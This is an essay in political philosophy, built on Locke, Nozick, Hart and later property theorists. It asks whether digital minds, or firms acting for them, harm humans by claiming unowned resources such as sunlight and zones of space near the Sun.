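# Claiming unowned resources for digital minds, and whether it harms humans

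## The question and the terms it needs

An unowned resource is a natural thing that nobody yet has a right to exclude others from, such as fish in the open sea, the rock of an asteroid or sunlight in space. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about how such a thing can become property and what its first taker owes to those who come later. Digital minds would be a new kind of claimant. They are minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that matter morally, and experts disagree about whether any exist now. If digital minds, or people acting for them, one day claim sunlight, matter or orbital space that nobody owns but that humans would later have used, does the claim harm those humans or only fail to benefit them?

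Philosophers seem to have written little directly on whether claiming unowned resources for digital minds harms humans. They have written a good deal about related cases, such as fencing off common land, owning a well in a desert, and refusing to throw someone a rope. Most were not discussing digital minds, so applying their work here goes beyond what they wrote.

### Four cases

In the shading case, collectors built for digital minds reduce the sunlight reaching existing farms and solar panels, so harvests and power output fall. People depended on that light, though nobody owned it before it arrived.

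In the first-claim case, digital minds claim an unused zone of space near the Sun, where a collector gathers far more energy than one of the same size near Earth (four times as much at half Earth's distance from the Sun). Humans have no equipment there. Without the claim, they would have started using the zone fifty years later, but because of it they never do.

The exclusion case continues the story. Humans set out anyway and arrive at the zone, and the digital minds keep them out by force.

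In the plenty case, digital minds claim one zone, but humans can use equally good neighboring zones at no extra cost.

In the shading case, unlike the first-claim case, humans already depend on what they lose. The plenty case differs from the first-claim case in that humans can replace anything they lose. The exclusion case adds only force to the first-claim case. Whether force makes a moral difference is less clear than it looks, since a claim that nobody would ever enforce hardly keeps anyone away.

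### Who would claim, and why so much

A digital mind able to plan and build might make such a claim for itself. A firm that runs digital minds, or a state in which they run, might also make the claim for them, and a digital mind could then live off a claim it had no part in making, as an infant heir lives off an estate. The humans who lose the zone lose the same amount either way, but who gains, and who has wronged them, if anyone has, depends on who makes the claim. A firm that claims a zone to run digital workers there will presumably pass much of the gain to its shareholders, who may be human. The interests of digital minds would then justify less of the claim than they seem to.

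The claims could be large because digital minds could use many resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a super-beneficiary as a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Some ways a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary are speculative, such as having pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Others require little more than cheap computers. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow enormously within a fraction of a human lifetime, until it reached limits set by natural resources or something else. Each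 mind would probably also cost less to sustain than a human body. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. A digital mind with more hardware can also run faster. It might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and extra resources would give it more subjective time almost in proportion, at least until the hardware neared its limits.

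Not every super-beneficiary would need many resources. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind would have no use for a zone near the Sun. The demand for resources comes from copying minds, running them faster and making them larger. How much that demand matters morally depends partly on what the energy is for. People who agree with Jan Narveson that morality concerns making people happy, and gives no reason to make more happy people, will see no gain in a zone that serves only to create new minds. But they can see a gain in one that keeps existing minds running or speeds them up.

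A simple utilitarian would give every resource to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Few others would agree. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best result, and on many of these views, giving away one's own goods on that scale goes beyond duty, while giving away other people's is wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that human interests can suffer even if nobody breaks such a rule, because digital minds may have stronger claims than humans to state aid or natural resources, which would reduce what humans can defensibly ask for. This matters most for things that have no owner, since a rule against giving away other people's goods doesn't protect people's hopes of claiming an unowned zone.

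Forecasts of when such minds might exist are shaky. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, a 20% chance that the first would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first appeared by 2040, respondents expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. They mostly expected companies to make them, and some mentioned production in space. They expected super-beneficiaries to account for little of all digital welfare in the first decade (a median of 7.5%). But the survey counted only minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare as super-beneficiaries, so this estimate doesn't bear on claims that rest on digital minds being cheap or numerous.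 The sample probably leaned towards people who take digital minds seriously.

Newer estimates measure different things. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though these figures could be off by several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems with observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are conscious, and does not expect computing power to be a hard limit on their number. If Shiller is right about computing power, a scramble for sunlight before 2050 is less likely than the number of systems suggests. In a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, reported in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39% of respondents thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 6% thought that some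 present ones were. Respondents could not choose an agnostic answer.

### Liberties, claim-rights and appropriation

Before anyone claims the zone near the Sun, everybody may use it. In the terms of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, each person has a liberty to use it, which means only that they have no duty not to. A liberty gives little protection. If two walkers are both at liberty to pick the blackberries on a common, whoever gets there first does the other no wrong by picking them. A claim-right gives more protection, because it places other people under a duty to the person who holds it. Once the first walker has the berries in her basket, she has a claim-right that the second leave them alone.

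Appropriation is an act meant to turn an unowned resource into someone's property, so that others must keep off it. It goes further than use. Digital minds could collect light in the zone for centuries without claiming that anyone else had to stay away, and humans who came later would find it crowded but would do no wrong by using it too. If the digital minds validly appropriate the zone, the latecomers lose the liberty to use it and have a duty to keep off, though they never agreed to one. How one party can impose such a duty on everyone else is an old puzzle in the theory of property.

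The shading case need not involve appropriation, since collectors can block light without anyone claiming to own it. The farmers had a liberty to use the sunlight, but much of the case depends on the separate question of whether they also had a claim-right to keep receiving it.

### Harm, wrong and failure to benefit

On a common account, harming someone means making them worse off than in some comparison situation, called the baseline. Failing to benefit them means leaving them no worse off than the baseline when one could have made them better off. Wronging them means breaching a duty owed to them, so every wrong violates a claim-right.

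Harming someone, wronging them and withholding something from them are different things. When a second baker opens across the street and sells better bread, the first loses half her customers. He has made her worse off, but hardly anyone thinks he wronged her, since she had a liberty to seek those customers and no claim-right to keep them. An intruder who sleeps in an empty house and leaves it as he found it wrongs the owner but may do him no harm. A parent who does not feed a child only withholds something, but gravely wrongs the child.

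A first claim might therefore harm humans without giving them grounds for complaint, just as the first baker has none. It might also leave them no worse off than before and yet take something that was partly theirs.

Whether the first walker harms the second depends largely on the baseline. The second walker, who finds the blackberry bushes bare, is no worse off than she was that morning, but she is worse off than if the first walker had stayed at home. The first-claim case is similar, but over fifty years instead of an hour.

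### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers hold that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent the same harm. In a pair of examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, one victim dies because somebody pushes his head under water, and another, who cannot swim, dies because somebody does not save him. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that this difference matters in itself.

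James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied in 1989 that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns justification more than blame. Overriding a person's right not to be harmed takes much stronger reasons than overriding a right to be helped, but violating either without good reason, as Smith and Jones do, can be equally vile. He compared this to the right to keep the police out of one's home, which is easier to override than the right to keep out ordinary citizens, even though an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Quinn's version is the relevant one for digital minds because they would have a justification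 to offer, namely how many of them gain and how much.

Suppose the energy available near the Sun could support a million humans or, at the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, 120 million digital minds. If claiming it for digital minds only fails to benefit the million humans, supporting the 120 million seems to be reason enough, much as a rescuer with one boat may go to the larger group. If the claim harms the humans, the ratio may not be enough. Philippa Foot thought it wrong for a judge to frame and kill one innocent man to save five others from a riot. Someone who agrees with her may accept that saving some larger number would justify the killing, but deny that a ratio of 120 to one would. Losing a zone in space is a lesser harm than being executed, though, and lesser harms need less to justify them.

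The doctrine also doesn't forbid all harm done for a greater good. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Many think she may, although turning it would kill the one, while leaving it would only let the five die. (Thomson later decided that the bystander may not.) In Frances Kamm's version, there are five people on each track, and the bystander must leave the trolley alone. That is hard to explain unless doing harm is still worse than allowing it. On this view, large gains to digital minds might justify some harm to humans, but the gains would have to be larger than those needed to justify merely not helping humans.

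It is unclear whether claiming a resource counts as doing harm or allowing it. Digital minds might claim a zone without any thought of humans, but harm can be done unintentionally, as when a driver runs someone over without noticing and kills him. Claiming is an act, but that does not settle the question either. Some philosophers say that a benefactor who calls her lawyer to cancel a payment, and so lets a child starve, has acted but has only allowed the death. Several rival analyses of the distinction differ on whether removing something that another person was going to use does harm or allows it.

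### Three positions

According to the first position, claiming an unowned resource harms no one, because latecomers lose only the chance to use something that was never theirs. According to the second, a claim harms anyone it leaves worse off and is legitimate only if it meets the Lockean proviso, John Locke's condition that the claimant leave "enough, and as good" for others. According to the third, natural resources belong to everyone from the start, so anyone who claims one takes from everyone else and owes them compensation.

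## The view that a first claim harms no one

The first position rests on comparing what humans have before and after the claim, and in the first-claim case the two look the same. The day after the digital minds claim the zone near the Sun, humans still have all their farms, houses and power stations. They lose their liberty to use the zone, but nobody owed it to them to keep the zone empty until they were ready.

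### The race for the banknote

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described such a race in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955; Portuguese translation, Hart, 2022). Two people out walking see a ten-dollar note in the road, with no clue to its owner. Neither has a duty to let the other pick it up, so each is at liberty to get there first. They still have other duties, such as not to kill or injure each other. Hart thought the moral standing of all economic competition depends on liberties of this kind. In a footnote he added that people may pursue desires that don't aim at coercing or injuring anyone, even when scarcity means that one person's success frustrates another.

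Hardly anyone would say that the slower walker has a complaint about missing the note, or that someone who finds the blackberry bushes already picked has one. If claiming unowned resources first is the same kind of race, humans have no complaint either. How much good the winner does with the note doesn't matter. So on this view, a single digital mind could claim a zone whose energy would have supported a million humans without having to show that it gained more than they lost.

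Hart wrote that in extreme scarcity the distinction between competing with people and coercing them isn't worth drawing, and that it would be pedantic to tell the starving they are free. His example therefore supports a first claim only while humans have enough else to live on. They would if digital minds claimed one unused zone, but they might not if digital minds claimed most of the sunlight in the solar system.

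### Libertarians who reject any proviso

The banknote is about competing for things. Some libertarians, who hold that people own their own bodies and labor, use similar reasoning to explain how people come to own land and other natural resources. Many of them accept some version of the Lockean proviso. Others reject it, as Jesse Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, notes, because they see it as an ad hoc restriction on the power to acquire property. (Spafford himself thinks the proviso is more basic than self-ownership, and that it rules out almost all ownership of natural resources.)

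In *For a New Liberty* (1973), Murray Rothbard argued that people own themselves and therefore their labor. Whoever first works on an unused thing owns it, because he has put labor into it and nobody else has. A sculptor owns the statue he makes from clay, although he didn't make the clay, and a pioneer owns the field he clears, although he didn't make the soil. Otherwise, either some other group would own the result or everyone in the world would own an equal share, and Rothbard found both indefensible. On this argument, a latecomer has no complaint, because she put no labor into the thing. The argument also limits what the first comer gets. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard said that a castaway who proclaims himself owner of a whole island owns only the part he settles and uses. Digital minds that only marked out the zone with beacons would presumably own none of it, but if they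 filled it with collectors they would own it, however little they left for anyone else.

Jan Narveson argues that the first person to begin using an unowned thing may keep it, whether or not she leaves enough for others. Before anyone acts, he writes, the world is "just stuff", with no moral qualities and no owner, and the state of nature (life before government) has no rules about anything. In an exchange in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), he called the idea that humankind owns the Earth in common and equally "untenable". He also holds that liberty means freedom from interference. The first comer interfered with no one, because nobody else was using the thing when she began, but a second comer who takes it over interferes with what she is already doing.

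Edward Feser gave the most explicit argument, in "There Is No Such Thing as an Unjust Initial Acquisition" (2005). It has three premises:

1. If A commits an injustice in acquiring a thing, there must be someone, B, whom A wrongs.
2. A wrongs B by acquiring the thing only if B had a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a thing that nobody owns.

It follows that A wrongs no one by acquiring an unowned thing. Feser also made the stronger claim that a first acquisition is neither just nor unjust, because the concept of justice doesn't apply until somebody owns something.

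Feser concludes that the first claimant *wrongs* nobody, but a claimant can make people worse off without wronging them, as the second baker did. To show that the claim harms nobody, a defender must add that losing the chance to use a thing is no loss, or not one that counts. Some defenders may not care much about this step, on the grounds that if humans have no right against the claim, it makes little difference whether we call their disappointment a harm.

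### Using a thing and owning it

Suppose the faster walker picks up the banknote, puts it under a stone, announces that it is hers and goes home. Her liberty to pick it up explains why she did nothing wrong in taking it, but not why the other walker must now leave it there.

Peter Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, bases his reply to Feser on this difference between using a thing and owning it. He agrees that natural resources are initially unowned, and rejects as crazy the view that everyone owns them jointly and may use them only by collective consent. So A wrongs nobody by using one. But A also treats the resource as her own, which includes using reasonable force to keep B away from it, and Vallentyne asks whether that violates B's rights.

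If A is holding a thing, B can take it only by using force on her body, and she does him no wrong by resisting. Her right over her own body justifies the resistance, and she would have that right even if she didn't own the thing. Now suppose A has watered an apple tree and means to come back for the apples. B picks some, and A returns and drives him off, though he hasn't touched her. Whether she wrongs him depends on whether she came to own the tree. If she did, she is only enforcing her rights. If nobody owns it, B was at liberty to pick the apples, and A violates his rights by using force on him.

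A defender of Feser might answer that if nobody owns the tree, nothing prevents A from acquiring it. Vallentyne replies by distinguishing two levels of rules about things. First-order rules determine who has which liberties, claim-rights and duties now. For an unowned tree, everyone has a liberty to use it and nobody has a claim-right. Second-order rules determine how those positions can change, including who has the power to acquire a claim-right and what immunity others have against losing their liberties through someone else's act. "Whoever stakes a claim becomes the owner" is a second-order rule, as are "whoever stakes a claim becomes the owner if she leaves enough and as good" and "the owner is whoever the king names". All three are consistent with the tree's being unowned, so that fact alone can't determine which rule applies.

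The same reasoning undercuts Narveson's picture of a world of mere stuff. If the state of nature has no rules, it has no rule that staking a claim creates duties for everyone else.

Vallentyne claims only that a resource's being unowned doesn't imply that people can appropriate it without meeting a proviso. He doesn't claim to have refuted the view that they can. His argument raises the same problem for anyone who thinks that humans keep their liberty to use the zone forever, whatever digital minds do there. That view also relies on a second-order rule, which its supporters have to defend.

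Vallentyne also sets aside one argument that doesn't depend on the resource being unowned. The economist Israel Kirzner held that whoever discovers a resource, or a valuable new use for one, creates it as an economic resource. Vallentyne agrees that creators own what they create without having to leave enough for others, but he doesn't think discoverers are often creators. The first-claim case supports his view. Humans would have found the same use for the zone fifty years later, so the digital minds brought a discovery forward, which is worth something, but much less than creating the zone.

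### Can one party bind everyone else?

Vallentyne only asks for a justification of the power to appropriate, while Kant denies that any individual acting alone could have such a power. If A can put B under a duty just by doing something to land, B's freedom to move around and use things depends on A's choices, although the two are equals and B agreed to nothing. Samuel Pufendorf had already argued in the seventeenth century that seizing a thing is a mere bodily act, which can't reduce other people's rights unless they consent. Kant thought that even consent was not enough, and that ownership became fully rightful only under the laws of a state, which unite the wills of all its members. On his view, the digital minds' claim to the zone could fully bind humans only under a law made in the name of both.

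Hart's own theory of rights doesn't help the first claimant much either. He held that to have a right is to have a moral justification for limiting someone else's freedom. According to course notes from Pomona College, he accepted two kinds of justification. Either the right comes from something the other person voluntarily did, such as making a promise, or respecting it is necessary to keep everyone equally free. Humans who reach the zone fifty years later have promised the digital minds nothing, so the digital minds would have to show that keeping humans out preserves equal freedom. The banknote example doesn't show this.

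Bas van der Vossen's *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* defends the first claimant by arguing that we put one another under duties without consent all the time. If Andy shaves his head and then grows his hair back, Beth now has a duty not to touch it. Nobody thinks this makes Andy Beth's lawgiver, because she always had a duty not to touch him without permission, and he has only changed the facts to which it applies. Van der Vossen calls this duty-alteration. In duty-activation, someone revives a duty that another person had before, as when Andy withdraws his permission for Beth to touch him. But he argues that equals cannot create entirely new duties for one another by an act of will. Andy cannot oblige Beth to meet him for coffee, for example.

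Van der Vossen concedes that the objection would be fatal if appropriation created duties in this way, but he thinks appropriation only alters existing ones. On his view, everyone has a natural right to own whatever they successfully appropriate and a duty to respect what others successfully appropriate. Both exist in conditional form before anyone owns anything. When someone appropriates a field, they meet the condition, and the duty that other people already had now covers that field.

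This could look like a trick of wording, since a tyrant might equally say that his subjects have always had a conditional duty to do whatever he commands. So van der Vossen has to show that people have the conditional right. He relies on Joseph Raz's theory, on which a person has a right if some interest of theirs is reason enough to put others under a duty. People need secure control over things to feed and house themselves and to carry out their projects, and they also gain from living in a society that has property. They can't wait for everyone's consent (Locke remarked that people would have starved waiting for it) or for a legitimate state, which many people have never had. The tyrant can't use this defense, because everyone can own property at once but not everyone can rule everyone else.

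The interests that support the right also limit it. If early owners took everything, latecomers would have none of the benefits that the right exists to secure, and the owners would in effect decide whether latecomers could use their own natural right. Van der Vossen therefore requires appropriators to leave enough and as good for others, and he holds that owners can't insist on their property against people who have nothing. He may have answered Kant, but he has not defended the position of Rothbard, Narveson and Feser.

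The argument does not limit the right to humans. A digital mind with projects of its own would have the same interest in controlling things, though a firm would have it only through the people or digital minds it serves. The conditions also do not clearly protect humans in the first-claim case. Van der Vossen suggests that the chance to acquire property through trade or work might be enough to meet them, and humans who lose one zone near the Sun would still have the Earth. Rapid copying is a harder problem for his view. If every new copy of a digital mind may appropriate something, a fast-growing population could claim most of what is left before many living humans had claimed anything, and everyone could no longer exercise the right together.

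### Prevention and interference

Narveson avoids the question of how one person can bind another by distinguishing interference from prevention. He says we interfere with people when we stop them from doing something after they have started, or perhaps after they have formed the intention. Stopping them earlier is only prevention. So an owner who fences a field that nobody else had plans for prevents latecomers from using it but interferes with no one. Narveson accepts that a latecomer may then be a "starveling" who won't last long without taking whatever job somebody offers, but he denies that this is the fault of whoever makes the offer.

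Under this distinction, a first claim clearly does not harm humans. They have no equipment or work under way in the zone, so the digital minds only prevent them from using it.

Karl Widerquist, in *The Problem of Property*, thinks that the distinction between interfering with someone and only preventing them from acting has no moral importance. He imagines being born in a vacant lot while someone builds high walls around it. He has no plans to leave yet, and on Narveson's premises he has no right to the land outside. So the walls only prevent him from leaving, as do the spikes and guards that the builders add later. If the builders had waited until he tried to leave, they would have interfered with him. It is hard to believe that this timing determines whether they wronged him. Widerquist concludes that freedom from interference has to mean freedom from all the constraints that other people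 impose, including those in place before anyone ran into them.

Narveson could answer that the walls are wrong for another reason, because they imprison someone, whereas humans who can't enter one zone of space can go almost anywhere else. That is a fair point about how bad the exclusion is, but it depends on how much the prisoner loses and no longer on when the builders put up the walls. Anyone who accepts it also has to ask how much humans lose from a first claim.

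Widerquist also argues that if mere prevention is harmless, property owners can't complain about it either. Governments claimed the power to tax and regulate land before any present owner was born, so a tax only prevents owners from having stronger rights than they ever had. Many first comers treated land as a commons, which anyone could use and nobody could own, long before others fenced it. He adds that "unowned" doesn't mean "up for grabs", since the sea and the atmosphere are unowned and nobody can simply claim them. If humans had decided before any digital minds existed that the zone should stay open to all, then by Narveson's reasoning they would only have prevented the digital minds from owning it, and the digital minds would have no grounds to object.

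### The zone near the Sun

In the first case, the digital minds put collectors in the zone, gather light and claim nothing more. Hart's example fits this well. The light that strikes a collector is like the note in the walker's hand, and humans who arrive later and find the best places taken have lost a race. Those humans may not break the collectors, which belong to the digital minds if they obtained the materials fairly, and which may keep some of the minds alive. Van der Vossen similarly says that others have a duty not to disturb people who take shelter, but only because of duties they already had, and only while the people stay. Humans could take over any place that the digital minds left.

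A permanent claim covers much more, including the light that will reach the zone next year, which nobody has yet collected. Claiming all of it now is like claiming every banknote that will ever fall on that stretch of road because one got to the first one fairly. But if the collectors fill the zone and stay there, humans lose as much as they would if the collectors owned it, and the banknote example still gives humans no grounds for complaint. Hart's remark about extreme scarcity would support a complaint only if humans had little else, as in Robert Nozick's example of a desert with a single waterhole.

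The exclusion case is like Vallentyne's apple tree, at least if the humans arrive at an empty part of the zone. If staking a claim made the digital minds owners of the zone, they are enforcing a right when they drive the humans off. Otherwise, they are attacking people who are doing something they are at liberty to do, and they do harm by injuring them, even on accounts where merely removing a barrier to harm only allows it. Feser's second premise doesn't help the digital minds, because the humans can have a complaint without having had a right to the zone. They need only a right not to be attacked while they are breaking no duty, which a libertarian who believes in self-ownership already grants.

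In the first-claim case nobody uses force, because the humans stay at home. But they may stay at home because they know the digital minds would use force if they came. Hart counted threats as coercion, including those that leave a choice open but make it less attractive. If the claim isn't valid and the digital minds would enforce it anyway, they may be coercing the humans as well as getting there first.

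## The Lockean proviso and the view that a claim harms those it leaves worse off

Van der Vossen defends first claimants only if they leave enough and as good for others. This condition comes from John Locke. Many philosophers who accept it conclude that digital minds may claim an unowned zone if the claim leaves nobody worse off, and that they wrong anyone it does leave worse off. These philosophers disagree about what counts as leaving enough. On the strictest reading, digital minds could hardly own any zone permanently, while on the loosest they could take most of the sunlight in the solar system in return for a small payment.

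### Locke's argument

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke asked how one person could come to own part of an earth that God had given to humankind in common. He answered, as Rothbard later would, that a person owns his labor and joins it to whatever he takes out of its natural state. Locke's example is a man who gathers acorns under an oak and eats them. The man surely owns the acorns by the time he has eaten them, and Locke argues that if picking them up didn't make them his, carrying them home or boiling them couldn't have either. So the gatherer owns them at once, and no one else has a right to them, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others" (section 27).

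Section 33 explains why it matters what a claim leaves for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river does not injure the next man, who still has the whole river to drink from. Locke thought that someone who leaves as much as another person can use has in effect taken nothing, and that this holds for land as well as water where there is enough of both. Someone who has equally good land open to him but still wants his neighbor's plowed field wants the benefit of his neighbor's work.

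When resources are plentiful, a claim is like taking a drink from Locke's river, which leaves enough for everyone else. Humans who can use an equally good zone next door lose nothing, and if they insist on the occupied one, they presumably want the collectors in it.

Locke also limited waste. A person may take as much as he can use before it spoils, and the rest belongs to others (section 31). If the fruit he gathered rots, he has taken his neighbor's share and deserves punishment. If the grass rots inside his fence, the land counts as waste and anybody may take it. Since one man can work and consume only so much, Locke thought such limits kept holdings small until people agreed to value money, which doesn't rot.

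This would stop digital minds from holding a zone in which they had built nothing, because the light there would go to waste every day. It would do little to limit claims to resources they could use. A person can eat only so many acorns, but a population that can copy itself and run faster can use almost any amount of energy.

In section 37 Locke adds that a man who encloses and farms land increases the common stock of humankind. He says a farmed acre yields ten times as much as a wild one, and thinks a hundred times is nearer the truth. So someone who lives off ten farmed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to everyone else. Digital minds could make the same argument more strongly, since in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration each of them needs 1/120 of the energy a human needs. But the farmer gives away ninety acres only if he stops at ten. If his family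 grows tenfold and keeps all hundred acres, nobody outside the family gains any land. Likewise, the efficiency of digital minds would leave more for humans only if their numbers did not grow to match it.

### Whether Locke meant it as a requirement

In 1976, as Arthur (1987) reports in *Resource Acquisition and Harm*, Judith Jarvis Thomson took Locke's phrase "at least where" to make leaving enough and as good a sufficient condition of rightful acquisition. Most readers had taken it to be a necessary one. Similarly, a host who says that guests may smoke, at least in the garden, has not quite said that they may not smoke in the kitchen. Jeremy Waldron argued for the same reading in 1979. Layman, in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds his argument compelling and reports that Waldron thought Locke limited acquisition by the ban on waste and by a right of charity, which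 lets people in desperate need use other people's property to survive.

Section 35 fits this reading less well. Locke says there that nobody may enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent. His main reason is that the law of the land keeps it common. But he adds that the remaining land would not be as good for the other commoners as the whole had been, and he seems to count this against the person who encloses. The passage isn't decisive, because it concerns land that people already hold together by agreement.

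If Thomson and Waldron are right, Locke's clause settles the plenty case in favor of the digital minds but doesn't settle the first-claim case. The digital minds could then claim the zone if they used all of it and let in any humans who would otherwise die. Humans who only wanted to get richer there would have no complaint.

Whatever Locke meant, later writers have mostly treated the proviso as a requirement and defended it on its merits. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, quotes Widerquist's remark that if Locke did not intend such a requirement, perhaps he should have, since any justification of property is weak without it. Makovi rejects the proviso and points out that Locke explains at length why labor creates property but barely explains why the laborer must leave enough for others.

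### Why a strict proviso undoes earlier claims

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) doubted that mixing labor with a thing could explain ownership. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't gain the sea. It is unclear whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars has mixed his labor with the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same difficulty would arise if a digital mind put one collector into a zone millions of kilometers wide.

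But Nozick kept the proviso, because once someone owns a thing, everyone else loses the liberty to use it. He thought the crucial point was whether the appropriation leaves others worse off, which it needn't. Nobody is worse off if someone appropriates a grain of sand from Coney Island, since there are plenty of others, and the owner's use of a thing may bring people benefits that outweigh the lost liberty.

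Nozick argues that a strict proviso rules out even the earliest claims to a resource that later runs out. This counts against the common view that early appropriations were fine because there was once enough for everybody. Suppose there are ten equally good zones near the Sun, and ten claimants take one each, in turn. An eleventh, Z, finds none left. The tenth claim made Z worse off by leaving nothing to claim, so it breaks the proviso. The ninth claimant therefore took the last zone that anyone could rightfully claim, which made the tenth claimant worse off, so the ninth claim breaks the proviso too. The same reasoning reaches back to the first claim, even though it left nine equally good zones open.

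Nozick objects that this argument doesn't distinguish two ways of making people worse off. They may lose the chance to improve their situation by appropriating something, or they may lose the free use of something they could use before. A strict proviso forbids both, unless some other gain makes up for the lost chance to appropriate. A weak proviso forbids only the loss of free use. If the ten claimants leave Z room to collect light somewhere, Z can't own a zone but may still be as free to use one as before. In that case the weak proviso allows the tenth claim, so the argument can't go on to rule out the earlier ones. Nozick adds that the remaining users may be crowded, in which case appropriation would have to stop well before that point.

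Under the strict proviso, the digital minds in the first-claim case could hardly own the zone permanently, but they could use it temporarily. Nozick's argument concerns permanent property that owners can pass on. If the digital minds collected light for fifty years and left when the humans arrived, the humans would find as much to claim as if nobody had been there.

It also matters who counts among the "others." Schmidtz, in *Institution of Property*, notes that most theorists include people not yet born, partly because Locke's ultimate test for the use of resources was the preservation of humankind. This makes an early claim harder to defend than if the claimant owed something only to people alive at the time. The humans who would have reached the zone fifty years later then count even if they have not been conceived yet. New copies of digital minds presumably count too, if the minds themselves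 do. Z could then turn up within days, since someone could make Z, and the strict argument would undo human claims along with digital ones. A sensible amendment would require whoever makes new copies to provide for them out of what the maker already holds.

### The waterhole

Nozick adopts something like the weak proviso. A claim doesn't create permanent property if it leaves people who may no longer use the thing worse off. He doesn't count it against a claim that they have fewer chances to appropriate, or that the claimant uses the materials to compete with them in trade, as the second baker competes with the first.

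Nozick's main example is a desert with one waterhole. Nobody may appropriate it and then charge whatever he likes. The same applies to someone whose waterhole is the only one left after the others dry up, even if the drought is not his fault, unless his own precautions kept it from drying up. Nor may anyone get around the rule by claiming some of the water and buying the rest. The proviso also limits every later use of the property, which Nozick calls its "historical shadow". For example, the owner of the only island in an area can't order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

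In space, this rule gives humans little help in the first-claim case as long as the Earth has its own sunlight, because the zone is then like one waterhole among several. But if an asteroid strike filled the sky with dust and only power sent from the zone could keep people alive, the digital minds couldn't refuse humans that power or charge what they liked for it, even though they hadn't caused the shortage. The rule also covers small claims that add up to a large one, because Nozick forbids owners to worsen others' situation below the baseline, whether they act together or independently. If thousands of digital minds each claimed a modest patch and the patches together enclosed the Sun, none could defend its claim by pointing out how little it had taken.

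On Nozick's view, the owner in these cases never had a right to use the property in that way, so the emergency doesn't override any right. So if the humans in the exclusion case would die without the zone, they don't trespass by entering it, and digital minds who drive them off are attacking people who have done nothing wrong.

### Compensation

Nozick says that someone whose claim would otherwise break the proviso can still make it if he compensates other people so that they are no worse off. Suppose that, beginning fifty years from now, humans would have drawn 100 units of energy a year from the zone, using 30 units to obtain it, so the claim deprives them of 70 units a year. If the digital minds send them 70 units a year from that date, asking for nothing in return, the claim is legitimate, and the digital minds keep everything else they get from the zone. They could probably spare this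 much, since many digital minds could live on a little energy.

The digital minds may owe less than this, or nothing. Nozick counts the general benefits of private property in its favor, such as putting resources in the hands of people who can use them productively and letting people try new ideas without first convincing a central group. The French socialist Charles Fourier held that everyone was owed a guaranteed minimum because civilization had taken away their liberties to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick replied that only people for whom civilization was a net loss were owed compensation. By the same reasoning, if trade with digital minds had already made humans richer by more than the zone was worth to them, the digital minds would owe humans nothing for the zone.

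How much the proviso protects humans depends on the baseline, and Nozick's is low because he compares life under private ownership with life where nobody appropriates anything. *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann and Ogden, 2018) reports G. A. Cohen's objection that one person could apparently take all the land, provided she hired everyone else at a wage slightly better than the bare living they would have had as hunter-gatherers. Digital minds could meet the same condition by claiming the whole solar system and keeping humans a little above subsistence. In *Nozick on Appropriation*, Cohen concluded that people can accept self-ownership without accepting the very unequal ownership of the world that Nozick derived from it.

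It is also unclear which benefits count, because Nozick's list concerns a whole system of property while his proviso concerns particular claims. Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, considers the reply that if the system is justified, each part of it must be, just as a life-saving operation justifies cutting open the patient's chest. But the operation would not justify leaving a toy car in the chest, because the car does nothing to save the patient. So the benefits of the system support a particular claim only if that claim helps to produce them. If digital minds cure human diseases using computers on Earth, those cures do not support their claim near the Sun.

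Spafford has a more radical objection. Appropriation changes only who may do what, and such a change has no physical effects, so it can't benefit or compensate anyone. The power comes from the collectors, not from the digital minds' right to exclude humans. A defender of Nozick might answer that nobody builds collectors without expecting to keep them. That seems true, but the expectation would encourage building whether or not the right was genuine.

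Arthur argues that libertarians who start from the Lockean proviso have to go much further than Nozick, because the usual way of acquiring property under capitalism is unjust by the proviso's standard. In his view, they must either give up their individualistic, state-of-nature approach to economic justice or accept that whoever appropriates a natural resource owes compensation to the people who get no share of it. In the first-claim case, humans get no share of the zone, so the digital minds would have to compensate them and could not simply cite the other advantages of a world with private property. In the plenty case, humans can still take a share as good as the one the digital minds took, so the reason for compensation seems to disappear.

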